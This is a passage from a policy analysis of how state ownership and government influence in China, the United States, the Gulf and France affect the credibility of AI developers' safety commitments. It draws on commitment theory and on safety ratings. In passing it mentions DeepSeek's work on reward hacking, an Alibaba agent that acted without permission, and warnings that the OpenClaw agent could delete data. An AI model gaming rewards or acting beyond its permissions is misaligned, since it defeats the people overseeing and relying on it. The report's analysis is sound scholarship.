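### Abu Dhabi and Riyadh

In the Gulf, the state's influence on AI companies is easy to see because senior officials chair them. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates and a brother of its president, chairs G42, Abu Dhabi's main AI group. Mubadala, a sovereign wealth fund, is a shareholder in G42. The two founded the investment company MGX in 2024, and Sheikh Tahnoon chairs that as well. Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund owns Humain, which launched in May 2025. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman, who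 is also prime minister, chairs both the fund and Humain.

The distinction between owning a company, voting its shares, appointing its leaders and giving it orders therefore matters less here. The national security adviser does not need to send G42 instructions. G42 nevertheless made the same kind of promises as other AI companies when it signed the Seoul commitments. The Technology Innovation Institute, a research body of the Abu Dhabi government, also signed them.

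The American government also has influence over G42. When Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in April 2024, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board, and the two companies gave binding assurances to the American and Emirati governments. G42 had by then been cutting its ties with Chinese suppliers. G42 and Humain also need American licences to import advanced chips, and the Commerce Department attached security and reporting conditions to the licences it approved in November 2025. An inspector who looked only at G42's owners would miss the American government's power to cut off its supply of these chips.

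Gulf states also own shares in American developers. MGX has invested in OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic, and Humain put $3 billion into xAI shortly before SpaceX announced its takeover of xAI in February 2026. The investment announcements did not mention board seats or vetoes. Such rights are hard to obtain because American regulators closely screen deals that give a foreign government a board seat or access to sensitive technical information.

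An investor without rights can still have influence if the company expects to need more money. In a July 2025 message to staff that WIRED published, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the prospect of investing in later rounds could give Gulf investors some soft power, but he concluded that the company should still seek their money. There is no public evidence that any Gulf investor has used such influence on a safety decision.

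### Europe

European governments mostly hold small stakes through public investment banks. Bpifrance, which belongs to the French state and a public financial institution, has taken part in funding rounds for the French developer Mistral. The Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML has been Mistral's largest outside shareholder since 2025. Bpifrance's rights at Mistral are not public. If they included a veto over investments from other member states, a challenger would have good grounds to contest it under the European Court of Justice's golden-share rulings.

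### Comparing the four

The table covers formal limits and what is publicly known about their use.

| | China | United States | UAE and Saudi Arabia | France |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main channels | Party organisations, golden shares, state investors, regulators | Export controls, requests before release, government contracts | State ownership, officials as chairmen | Minority stakes, regulation |
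| Courts | No established appeal against party bodies | Open to companies, but slow and deferential on security | Of little use against a company's own chairman | Open to companies, with European law above national law |
| Published terms | Rare; Weibo's are partly public | Intel's agreement is public, the AI framework is not | Owners are known, their rights mostly are not | Investor is known, its rights are not |
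| Press | State-controlled, though financial outlets report on deals | Free, and revealed much of the June dealings | Tightly restricted | Free |
| Right to refuse | Exists on paper for private companies | Exists for requests, not for export-control orders | None visible | Exists beyond what the law requires |
| Visible to outsiders | Shareholders and some directors | Withdrawals and some of the reasons | The chairmen, but not their instructions | Investors and published rules |

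### A difference in kind or in degree

Anthropic publicly said its government was wrong on the day the order arrived, and continued to do business with that government afterwards. No Chinese AI developer is known to have done anything comparable, and the suspension of Ant's listing after Jack Ma's 2020 speech gives Chinese companies good reason to keep quiet. Paisner, a single shareholder, has forced the release of papers about a cabinet department, which nobody could do to the Cyberspace Administration over Weibo. On this view, the limits on American officials make state influence in the United States different in kind from that in China, because those officials must expect a company, a court or a newspaper to expose what they do, and may act differently as a result.

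American companies have also refused government demands. In early 2026, Anthropic would not drop limits on the military's use of its models for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Defense Department then designated the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued. A federal judge in California temporarily blocked the designation in March, but in April an appeals court declined to suspend a parallel one. The penalty was severe, but Anthropic kept its position and stayed in business.

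A foreign government might reasonably see only a difference of degree in the same events. It wants to know whether officials can stop a release, see confidential test results and keep foreigners out. In June, American officials stopped a release and kept foreigners out within hours. The controls lasted 18 days, less time than most lawsuits take to reach a first ruling. Anthropic had a right to object, but its models came back through government approval, along with a new filter and promises of closer cooperation. Before the June order, the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, had warned that vetting models in advance could quickly resemble Beijing's veto over AI products. American courts and newspapers also mainly serve Americans. A ministry in Beijing or Brasília could read about a withdrawn model but could not compel anyone to explain the withdrawal.

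No American developer is known to have released a frontier model despite a US government request to wait. Anthropic's refusal concerned a contract, and OpenAI accepted the request it received. If a company declined such a request, launched on schedule and suffered no retaliation, the case for a difference in kind would be much stronger.

On present evidence, the American limits affect what outsiders find out more than what officials can do in the first few weeks. That is still a large advantage for anyone checking a promise, since the June order became public the same evening, while a veto at Weibo might never become public. It helps less when a foreign evaluator needs access to the model. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped to test Fable's safeguards before launch. As worded, the order of 12 June would have denied its foreign staff, like all other foreigners, access to the model,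 and it is unclear whether the unpublished framework will restore their access before the next release.

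## How state influence changes the credibility of a safety promise

Officials in Beijing and Washington have both shown that they can overrule a technology company. This power could make the company's safety promises less believable, but a government can also make a company keep its promises. The effect on credibility depends on why people believe a promise.

### Why anyone believes a promise

Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) points out that a corporation's "right" to be sued is its power to make promises. Companies don't want to be sued, but nobody would lend money to a company that could not be sued. The lender believes the borrower's promise because a court will make default expensive, even if the borrower later wants to default.

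The voluntary safety commitments have no such backing, so their force has to come from the company's reputation and any costs it has imposed on itself. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished two ways a government can convince others it is serious. It can tie its hands by creating a penalty that applies only if it backs down, such as the anger of voters who heard its leader make a public vow. Or it can sink costs by spending in advance, for example to mobilise troops. In Fearon's model, leaders do better on average by tying their hands.

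An AI company that hires a large testing team incurs a sunk cost. This is some evidence of good intentions, since a company that planned to skip its tests would be unlikely to pay for testers. But the money is spent whether or not the company waits for the results, so the expense gives managers no reason to wait when a rival is about to launch. Publishing a risk threshold and promising to stop there does tie the company's hands, provided that somebody will notice a breach and penalize the company for it.

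A company can abandon a public safety promise without the state asking it to. Anthropic promised to pause developing its models if its safety measures were inadequate, but dropped the promise in February 2026. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) reports that the company cited collective action problems, meaning roughly that one developer achieves little by stopping if the others carry on. The policy director of METR, an organisation that helped to develop the original policy, criticised the change, but nobody could prevent it. No official is known to have asked for it.

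Schelling also noticed that people often promise things that nobody else can observe. Someone who buys a vote in a secret ballot has to pay according to who wins, because they can't check how the seller voted. It is similarly hard to show that a government has broken a promise to stimulate exports "as much as possible". The words "as appropriate" in the Seoul text and "realistic" in the Chinese one likewise let a company argue that it has kept its promise.

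A promise can also fail because the person enforcing it lets the promisor off. Schelling imagined a house buyer who makes a binding $5,000 bet with a third person that he will pay no more than $16,000. The seller then has to accept $16,000, unless the seller can find the third person and pay them to cancel the bet. A safety promise that a government enforces has the same weakness, because if the government wants the model released, it can excuse the company, and nobody else is in a position to object.

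### Governments that cannot bind themselves

Governments have trouble making believable promises because they can change the rules later. North and Weingast (1989), in *Constitutions and Commitment*, studied this problem in seventeenth-century England. In 1617 James I borrowed about £100,000 in London for one year at 10%. After a year he paid the interest but not the principal, and forced the lenders to renew the loan. The Crown cut the rate to 8% in 1624 and did not repay the loan until 1628.

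The king had a reason to treat his lenders well, since he would need to borrow again. North and Weingast argue that such reasons stop being enough in a crisis. A ruler fighting a war for survival cares much more about having money now than about the terms of future loans.

The English government became believable to lenders after the revolution of 1688 because it could no longer act alone. The Crown needed Parliament's consent to change the terms of a loan, and it could not dismiss judges for ruling against it. Parliament represented the people who had money to lend. Government debt grew from about £1 million to nearly £17 million in nine years, while the interest rate on long-term loans fell from 14% in the early 1690s to 3% in the 1730s. Lenders presumably offered much more money at a lower rate because they thought the risk had fallen.

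An additional veto does not always make a promise safer. Stasavage (2002), in *Credible commitment in early modern Europe*, argued that the effect depends on the interests of the different groups in a society. Parliament's veto protected lenders because lenders had influence in Parliament. A golden share also adds a veto holder, but this helps a safety promise only if the holder wants the company to keep it.

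China has no independent court or legislature that could hold the party leadership to its stated policy on AI. The leadership may well keep its word, but others can judge that only from its reputation and interests. American courts and elections constrain the government more, though the June 2026 order against Anthropic took effect before either could affect it. Both governments also describe AI as a high-stakes contest. If either believed it was about to lose, it would value its reputation for keeping promises less, as kings did when they were at war.

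### What embedding changes

State embedding can weaken a safety promise because more people have to remain willing to keep it. If a company with officials inside it has promised to hold back a dangerous model, both its managers and the officials must stay committed. The officials may want the model for other purposes, and an agency waiting to use it is badly placed to insist on more tests. A legal scholar whom Zhang and colleagues cite argues that the Chinese government's roles as policymaker, investor, supplier, customer and regulator pull its AI rules in different directions.

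State influence can also silence the people who would object. In early 2025 some DeepSeek employees reportedly had to surrender their passports because they had access to information that might count as state secrets, according to the Carnegie Endowment. An engineer in that position who saw the company skip a test would risk far more by speaking out than someone bound by an ordinary confidentiality agreement. Carnegie also expected Chinese developers, which had previously had wide latitude on frontier safety, to become more hesitant to depart from what the Party seemed to want. A company might then avoid adopting safety rules stricter than the government's.

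There is no publicly known case of officials ordering a Chinese developer to break a safety promise. This is weak evidence that it has not happened, because secrecy rules and party discipline would tend to keep such a case hidden.

Embedding could also strengthen a promise by solving the problem Anthropic cited. If every developer would finish its tests before launching as long as its rivals did too, a state with influence over all of them could make them all do so. China already does something like this for political content. Under the 2023 rules, companies must register a public chatbot and pass a security assessment before launch, and specialised teams from the Cyberspace Administration audit how models answer politically sensitive questions. The number of services filed with the agency rose from 64 in 2023 to 238 in 2024. No company can get ahead by skipping the assessment, because none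 may launch without it. If officials cared as much about whether a model could help someone build a weapon, Chinese promises on that subject might become more reliable than American ones.

But those assessments come from regulation. They would work the same way if no official sat on any company's board, which suggests embedding may make little difference where the state already has full power through law. The crackdown on Chinese technology companies between 2020 and 2022 supports this view. Regulators investigated the ride-hailing company Didi days after it listed in New York, and the government wiped out much of the private tutoring industry.

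DeepSeek is an even better test of whether state influence depends on owning shares. In early 2025, more than a year before any state investor appeared on its shareholder register, officials in Zhejiang province were reportedly screening investors who wanted to meet its managers and had told headhunters to stop approaching its staff. DeepSeek may have had a party organisation at the time, but officials outside the company imposed these restrictions. The June 2026 order against Anthropic did not depend on state shareholding either.

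There are two reasons to think board seats add to the state's legal powers. First, state bodies acquired seats in some technology companies during the same crackdown, which would have been pointless if their legal powers already gave them everything they wanted. Second, legal powers are slower to use and easier to contest, whereas an official on a company's board can make a request without first publishing a draft. In April 2023 the Cyberspace Administration published draft rules that would have made AI companies responsible for the truth and accuracy of all their training data and output. Chinese scholars criticised the draft in public, Baidu and other companies lobbied against it in private, and the final version in July was considerably softer.

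Embedding therefore probably adds little to the state's power over large decisions, such as whether a company may launch its main model. It could matter more for small ones, such as cutting three weeks of testing to one or leaving an awkward result out of a safety report. No regulator would issue a formal order about these things, but a state director or a party secretary could raise them in conversation. Outsiders are also least likely to observe these small decisions.

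### An illustrative calculation

State influence can make a safety promise more or less credible, depending on what the state wants. Suppose, using invented figures, that a company free of state influence keeps a certain safety promise 60% of the time. An embedded company might keep it 90% of the time if the state supports the promise, 60% if the state ignores it and 10% if the state opposes it.

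An outsider who does not know the state's position has to average over the possibilities. If the chances of support, indifference and opposition are 30%, 40% and 30%, the embedded company keeps its promise 54% of the time:

0.3 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.54

If the chances are 50%, 40% and 10%, the total is 70%:

0.5 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.70

The same degree of state embedding makes a company less reliable than an independent one when the state opposes its safety promise and more reliable when the state supports it. Opposition lowers reliability by 50 percentage points and support raises it by 30, so with these figures embedding helps on average only if support is more than five-thirds as likely as opposition.

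The difference is much larger for a group of companies. Each independent company breaks its promise 40% of the time, so all five in a group break it about 1% of the time (0.4 to the fifth power). Five embedded companies answer to the same state, and if that state opposes the promise, each breaks it 90% of the time and all five break it 59% of the time. Averaged over the state's possible positions under the first mix, all five break it about 18% of the time. Very little of the increase from 1% to 18% comes from the embedded companies' lower average reliability, because five unconnected companies that each kept the promise 54% of the time would all break it only 2% of the time.

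| | Independent companies | Embedded, 30/40/30 mix | Embedded, 50/40/10 mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| One company keeps its promise | 60% | 54% | 70% |
| All five keep it | 8% | 21% | 33% |
| All five break it | 1% | 18% | 6% |

Under the second mix, each embedded company is more reliable than an independent one, yet five embedded companies are about six times as likely as five independent ones to all fail together. How serious this is depends on the promise. If one careless release is enough to cause a disaster, safety depends on all five companies keeping their promises, which is more likely with embedded companies under both mixes. If safety depends on having at least one careful developer, perhaps to discover a danger and warn the others, joint failure is the main risk.

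A breach at one embedded company is also evidence that others have broken their promises. Under the first mix, learning of one such breach raises the probability of a breach at another embedded company from 46% to 67%. Learning of a breach at an independent company leaves the probability for the others at 40%.

The example exaggerates the contrast in some respects. Officials in Beijing, Shanghai and Hangzhou may not all want the same thing, and independent companies do influence each other, as Anthropic's reason for dropping its pause suggests. No Chinese company is entirely beyond the state's reach, so none can serve as the comparison. Suppose that regulators alone could raise an unembedded company's rate of keeping a promise to 80% by supporting the promise and lower it to 20% by opposing it. Under the first mix, such a company would keep its promise 54% of the time, the same as the embedded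 one, and five of them would all fail together 10% of the time. Embedding would then not change the average but would still raise the risk of joint failure.

Nobody can measure how likely a state is to support or oppose a company's safety commitments, but the past suggests that this likelihood changes quickly. The Carnegie Endowment found that Chinese leaders tend to favour growth when they believe China is behind in technology, and to reassert control when they feel strong. They regulated AI lightly from 2017 to early 2020, cracked down until late 2022, and relaxed their controls after ChatGPT showed that American developers were ahead. DeepSeek's success in early 2025 restored their confidence while the economy remained weak, which made their next move difficult to predict. The seventeen Chinese companies signed their commitments in December 2024, near the end of the looser period, so anyone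 relying on those commitments in 2027 needs to know what the state's priorities will be by then.

### What Chinese officials mean by safety

State support also varies by promise, because officials are most likely to back a promise that matches their own idea of safety. Their most detailed definition is a national standard for generative AI services that lists 31 risks. It was published in spring 2025 and has been in force since that November. Alex Colville of the China Media Project, a research group, notes that violations of "core socialist values" come first, including undermining national unity and endangering national security. Others concern discrimination, unfair commercial practices, individual rights and unreliable service. None of these categories covers a model that escapes control or helps someone build a weapon.

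The standard requires developers to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and update it at least monthly. It is formally a recommendation, but according to Colville, no company can legally launch a public model in China without meeting the Cyberspace Administration's standards.

One of the bodies that drafted the standard also helped write sample questions sold as a supplement to it. These classify advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power, and some academic research and public art as possible extremism. Colville asked three Chinese models to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture, a subject that the sample questions classify as a threat to national unity. The models from Zhipu and DeepSeek recommended none and described the government's efforts to protect minority cultures. Alibaba's model named some programmes but also promoted the government's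 own. The test was small, with one question put to three models, but the answers were what one would expect from the standard.

Ten of the seventeen companies that signed the Chinese safety commitments contributed to this standard. Work on it had begun by February 2024, so the signatories knew it was being written when they made their commitments in December 2024. Colville concludes that "safety" in the commitments probably means much the same as it does in the standard, with political security first.

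This conclusion is most convincing for the promise to red-team models before release. A company could run the 2,000 questions that the regulator requires and truthfully report that it had kept its promise, even if a foreign reader mistakenly took the promise to mean tests for biological weapons. The conclusion is less convincing for the promise to research frontier safety, which has no obvious purpose in a text about political content. Companies in many industries help write the standards that apply to them, which does not prove that they have no other idea of safety. Colville accepts that Chinese developers have their own safety benchmarks.

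Chinese officials have also paid growing attention to much larger dangers. The national emergency plan of February 2025 listed AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. Two months later, Xi Jinping told a Politburo study session that China should set up systems to monitor AI, warn of risks early and respond to emergencies. A national standards committee and the government's computer emergency team published the AI Safety Governance Framework in 2024 and updated it in 2025. The framework covers weapons of mass destruction and the loss of human control.

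Some of this attention has led to action. In November 2025 the ministry think tank CAICT reported on tests of fifteen code-writing models from Zhipu, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen family and rated two of them high-risk. It was concerned partly about how often people without expertise could obtain complete attack code. In early 2026 an open-source AI agent called OpenClaw spread rapidly through Chinese companies and local governments. Central regulators restricted its use at state-owned companies and government agencies without waiting for a disaster. The emergency team warned that the agent could misunderstand instructions and delete important emails or production data, which is a modest example of losing control of an AI system.

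But the governance framework is not binding, and Zhang and colleagues find that China's actual rules still deal mainly with content and ordinary security. Chen's *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (2026) reports that the authorities have since begun to build a safety benchmark for AI models, but it addresses concerns such as data leaks and false answers. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that Chinese policymakers largely regard AI as powerful but governable. Officials who think they can govern AI have less reason to stop a model's release because of what it might do.

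A single company's promises may differ widely in credibility because the Chinese state supports some more than others. It will almost certainly support a promise to test for political content. It would probably support one to keep weapons knowledge from terrorists, who threaten China too. Official documents endorse tests for loss of control, but no binding rule requires them, so the state is closer to indifferent about them. It is most likely to oppose a promise to publish test results or admit foreign evaluators, given how closely officials guard DeepSeek's staff.

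### The dispute over Beijing's sincerity

Chris McGuire, who led American policy on AI and China at the National Security Council under President Biden, is among the analysts most sceptical of Beijing's warnings about AI. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, he argues that the Chinese government sees safety talks mainly as a way to obtain technology. He cites its poor record on arms control agreements and Chinese military strategists who describe arms control as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages. He thinks Beijing would probably break any agreement that seriously constrained its AI development, and that nobody could verify compliance. He accepts that the United States and China both want to keep dangerous models away from terrorists. The two countries agreed in 2024 that humans must control any decision to use nuclear weapons, which he calls sensible,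 but he does not think that agreement can serve as a model for harder ones.

In *PRC State-centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights*, Wang (2026) finds a gap between what Beijing says about AI and what it does. China calls for inclusive AI that respects cultural diversity while using the technology to police its minorities. It also declined to sign the Council of Europe's AI convention and a 2024 declaration on military AI that dozens of countries supported. The refusals are weaker evidence of bad faith than the treatment of minorities, since a government that intended to cheat could have signed. The United States also stayed out of a 2026 declaration on military AI.

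Singer was more hopeful and saw a "surprising consensus" on safeguards between Chinese and Western developers in the December 2024 commitments. Matt Sheehan, also of the Carnegie Endowment, has argued that China's official idea of AI safety is beginning to include existential risks. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark wrote that China "cares about the same safety risks as us". Colville's analysis is partly a reply to all three.

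AI Frontiers takes a position in between, giving weight to the work of the Shanghai AI Laboratory. In July 2025, this state-backed institute and Concordia AI published a framework for managing frontier risks, with "yellow lines" that call for extra protection and "red lines" that a model must not cross. They also tested Chinese and foreign models for dangerous capabilities, using software from Britain's AI Security Institute. But the China AI Safety and Development Association, which called for early warning thresholds for catastrophic risks, had no budget or staff of its own. AI Frontiers concludes that frontier safety still comes second to economic growth.

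At the September 2026 White House summit, Xi urged that AI remain under human control while Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). In the Chinese account of the talks, described in Stan's *‘Always under human control’* (2026), Xi told Trump that their countries can jointly prevent the misuse of AI. A leader gives up very little by making such statements, so they are weak evidence for either side.

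The two camps are partly discussing different things. McGuire is concerned with agreements between governments, Colville with censorship, and Singer with companies' promises. Beijing could refuse to let Washington limit its AI development, censor every chatbot in China, and still want Chinese developers to keep dangerous models from terrorists. Beijing's sincerity today also matters less than the dispute implies. James I may have intended to repay his lenders when he borrowed in 1617. Anyone relying on a Chinese safety promise needs to know what officials will want when a bad test result threatens an important launch, and whether anything would stop them from changing their minds.

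McGuire's remedy could make this worse in the short term. He wants tighter export controls to extend the American lead from about eight months to eighteen or twenty-four, so that Beijing would fear American AI enough to negotiate seriously. But the last time Chinese leaders felt badly behind, after ChatGPT, they relaxed their rules to help companies catch up. Similar pressure now might make Beijing more willing to sign an agreement but less willing to let its companies wait for safety tests. McGuire could reasonably answer that cutting corners is less dangerous when a country is two years behind than when it is level.

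Some arguments for talking to Beijing hold even if it is insincere. The former American officials whom Chow interviewed value the talks because they show Washington how far Chinese AI has advanced and where it is weak. Schelling recommended that parties who distrust each other begin with small bargains, in which neither can lose much and each can see whether the other keeps its side. The proposed channel for reporting AI incidents could work this way if the two governments use it for minor incidents before they need it for a serious one.

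A safety rule would be stronger evidence of Beijing's intentions if enforcing it set back Beijing's other goals. Zhang and colleagues recommend that Chinese regulators require developers to test for catastrophic risks and maintain frontier safety policies. If regulators adopted such a rule and then delayed the release of a leading company's model because it had failed a test for weapons risks, sceptics would have good reason to reconsider.

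## Whether companies with state ties keep safety rules and promises

### The White House commitments

In July 2023, the year before the Seoul commitments, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House on subjects such as red-teaming, watermarking and protecting model weights from theft. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked what all sixteen had done by the end of 2024.

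The researchers split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had a programme for detecting insider threats. Two of them independently answered every question for every company. They agreed on 76% of the 480 answers and settled the rest with their colleagues. A company earned a point only if it had published the evidence itself, so leaks and press reports did not count for or against it.

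The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80% and Google at 77%, while Apple scored lowest at 13%. The seven original signatories averaged 69%, and the eight that joined in September 2023 averaged 45%. Companies averaged 92% on the watermarking commitment, partly because those that make no images or audio passed automatically, but only 17% on protecting model weights. The study also gives 22.9% for the model weights average, but the lower figure must be right, because eleven of the sixteen companies scored zero, three scored 66.7% and the other two scored at most 33.3%. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing non-public information with the government.

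These scores measure disclosure, so a company that protects its model weights well but doesn't disclose this gets the same zero as one that leaves them unprotected. Companies have good reasons not to disclose their security measures. The scoring was also generous in places. Meta earned the point for protecting children through its work with child-safety groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. Because nobody scored the companies before July 2023, the study cannot show that the promise changed any company's behaviour.

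None of the sixteen companies in the study was Chinese, and the study did not measure ties to governments. It is useful here mainly as a baseline for companies with little or no state embedding, which could document about half of what they had publicly promised their own government.

### Who published a framework after Seoul

By December 2025, twelve of the twenty companies that signed at Seoul or joined later had published the safety framework they had promised for February of that year. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* names the other eight. Six had published nothing: the three Chinese signatories (Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI), the American company Inflection, the French company Mistral and Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute. Zhang and colleagues also report that the Chinese signatories had not published frameworks. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had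 published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

Zhipu and Mistral had still not published a framework by 3 June 2026, almost sixteen months after the deadline, according to the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI. The index does not cover MiniMax or 01.AI, so the December count is the better evidence on them. MiniMax and 01.AI had little time because they joined only days before the deadline, but Nvidia and Magic joined at the same time and both published a framework.

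The evidence that state ties make companies less likely to keep this promise is weak, because a single new framework from one company could undo it. A generous definition of state-tied covers all three Chinese signatories and the two from Abu Dhabi, although no state stake in MiniMax has come to light. One of these five published a framework, compared with eleven of the other fifteen. If state ties had no bearing on publication, a result at least this lopsided would still occur about 6% of the time. If MiniMax published a framework, that figure would rise to about 21%.

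G42, the only one of the five to publish a framework, also fits the theory poorly. Its chairman is the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates. The Technology Innovation Institute, which belongs to the Abu Dhabi government, has no framework. G42 depends on American chips, and an American company has a seat on its board, so it had foreign partners to reassure. This may matter more than who owns it.

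Publication is also becoming a poorer test of whether American companies keep their promises. California's SB 53 has required large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework since 1 January 2026, with fines of up to $1 million, and a similar New York law takes effect in January 2027. Companies covered by these laws no longer publish voluntarily. Chinese developers face no such rule at home, so after 2025 a gap in publication between American and Chinese developers may reflect the law more than good faith.

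Publishing a framework fulfils only part of the promise. The index's reviewers found that the risk thresholds in published frameworks are rarely quantitative. OpenAI's leadership can override its safety advisory group, and xAI's framework names nobody with authority to act when a model crosses a threshold. The reviewers also concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned earlier pledges to pause, in some cases making a pause depend on what competitors do. Axios treated this as the main news in the ratings in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Competition appears to have been enough to cause the retreat without any state shareholder.

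### The 2026 safety ratings

The Future of Life Institute has seven outside experts grade each company in six areas, from risk assessment to governance, using 37 indicators. The July 2026 edition covers nine developers and uses evidence up to 3 June. Scores follow the American grade scale, on which 4.0 is an A and 1.0 is a D. The last column of the table is based on the ownership evidence in earlier sections.

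| Company | Score | Own safety framework | Known state shareholding at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | Published | A Gulf state investor |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | Published | A Gulf state investor |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | Published | None known |
| Meta | 1.32 | Published | None known |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | 0.88 | None | 4.9% government bodies, 3.5% a public university |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | None | Golden share in a different Alibaba subsidiary |
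| xAI | 0.65 | Published | Gulf state investors |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | None | None known before its first funding round |
| Mistral | 0.33 | None | A French public investment bank |

The five American companies score 1.78 on average and the three Chinese ones 0.74. But the scores within China do not suggest that state ownership explains the gap. Zhipu, with the largest traced state holding of the three, scored highest, and DeepSeek, which was only just taking its first outside money, scored lowest. Three companies are also too few to show that state money improves safety, and Zhipu probably looked more open because it had recently listed in Hong Kong and was the only one of the three to answer the institute's survey.

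Some of the indicators would favour American companies no matter how safe their Chinese rivals were. One gives credit for reporting to a G7 process, though China is not in the G7, and another for signing the European Union's code of practice. A third gives credit for endorsing the institute's own call to prohibit superintelligence, which Zhipu's chief executive signed. The institute tries to compensate by giving its reviewers a summary of the Chinese rules that apply in each area. The reviewers also included Zeng Yi, who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing, although individual grades are confidential.

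The reviewers' harshest comment on the Chinese companies was that deferring to government guidance on extreme risks amounts to "complete passivity". That is a fair criticism of a company that claims to have its own safety strategy. A Chinese developer could reply that its government decides what it may release, and that following government rules is more dependable than following a policy the company can rewrite, as four American developers have rewritten theirs. But the government's rules mostly do not cover extreme risks, which weakens this reply.

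The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it cannot verify what companies tell it and often cannot distinguish a secretive company from a careless one. This problem is worst where the state controls what a company may say. Its index cites a Reuters report that Beijing told DeepSeek not to speak to the media without approval. If that is right, DeepSeek's low score for sharing information partly reflects the government's wishes and is weak evidence of how carefully DeepSeek tests its models.

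### What Chinese developers have disclosed

Little of the testing that the Chinese commitments call for is public. Zhang and colleagues cite a Concordia AI survey in which only three of thirteen Chinese developers had published risk evaluation results. They also cite a review of more than 40 policy documents that found Chinese laboratories acknowledge the American practice of testing for dangerous capabilities but have not adopted it systematically.

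DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for the ability to copy themselves and carry out cyberattacks, but it has not published the evaluations. If the report is true, DeepSeek has done more than the commitments it signed in December 2024 clearly required, yet an outsider scoring it on public evidence would have to give it no credit for these tests.

CAICT tested fifteen Chinese models in 2025 but withheld most of the names when it reported the results, according to *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* in ChinAI, a newsletter that translates Chinese writing on AI. CAICT has since invited companies to register for another round. If it published names with the scores, outsiders could begin to compare developers by something other than their own claims.

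There are signs that Chinese companies are doing more on safety. Thirteen have signed a separate set of commitments on the safety of AI agents, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. Later issues of the newsletter, listed in *AI Safety in China* (2026), report that Zhipu released its GLM-5.3 model in stages, that ByteDance has a new safety department, and that DeepSeek has worked on reward hacking, in which an agent finds a way to score well without doing the task properly. The index's reviewers also credited Alibaba for disclosing how often its models misbehave and for its handling of an incident in which an agent acted without permission.

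The most specific disclosure came from Moonshot, which had signed neither the Seoul nor the Chinese commitments. *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (Baptista, 2026) reported the company's October 2026 announcement that it had reduced the hacking ability of its new model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. Moonshot did this by removing material on cyberattacks from the training data. The change lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). The previous model had scored 33%, so the new one was still far more capable of attacks than anything Moonshot had released before.

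Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, called the company's account frank but pointed out that outsiders could not check the figures until Moonshot released the weights, which it promised to do on 4 November. With the weights, outsiders can test the 81% figure, but the 90.5% figure comes from a version Moonshot kept private, so they must still trust the company about the size of the reduction. Anyone with the weights can also try to train the missing skills back in.

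Moonshot gave up some capability, and presumably some customers, without having promised to. It also had the largest traced state holding of the five independent developers. The public record does not show whether officials encouraged the decision. They had reason to welcome it, but a private company worried about its reputation could have made the same decision, and one case is not enough to determine whether state influence or concern for reputation explains it.

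### Why a handful of AI companies cannot settle the question

No two frontier developers are alike in everything except their state ties, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of those ties. Zhipu and Anthropic, for example, differ in their state shareholders, but also in the laws that apply to them, their revenue, their access to chips, the language of their public documents, and whether they publish their weights. Any of these differences could explain why one has a safety framework and the other does not. The nine rated companies are too few to separate nearly as many plausible explanations.

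Comparing companies within China removes some of these differences, but the state can influence every developer there. The United States has the opposite problem, because no leading developer has a state director.

A researcher could instead follow one company over time. DeepSeek took its first known state money in 2026, so the researcher could compare its earlier scores with those in a future edition of the index. But in the same months DeepSeek also raised far more private money and began preparing for a stock market listing. The disclosure rules that come with a listing might raise its score on their own.

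Better evidence would need data on hundreds of companies, only some of which gain or lose a tie to the state, and a measure of harm that does not depend on what the companies publish. Economists have both for mines, factories and power stations. But their studies measure different kinds of ties, and a finding about one kind is often a poor guide to another.

### Personal connections and worker deaths

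Fisman and Wang (2015), in *The Mortality Cost of Political Connections*, compared workplace death rates among listed Chinese companies in dangerous industries. They counted a company as connected if a senior executive had held a high government post. In their preferred estimates, the death rate at connected companies was two to three times the rate at other companies, depending on the sample.

Because connected companies might do more dangerous work, Fisman and Wang also looked at changes within the same company. They found that a company's death rate was higher when it had a connected executive than when it did not. Permanent differences between companies, such as an unusually deep mine, therefore cannot explain the result. But a company might hire a former official just as it expands into riskier work, and deaths would then rise after the appointment without being caused by it.

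The inspection records suggest how connections might lead to deaths. In years without a fatal accident, connected companies had fewer reported major safety violations than other companies. In years with a fatal accident, the rates were the same. The most likely explanation is that inspectors were lenient with connected companies until somebody died, which allowed those companies to avoid spending money on safety. After a fatal accident, connections seem to have given much less protection. Connected companies' share prices fell, and well-connected executives tended to leave.

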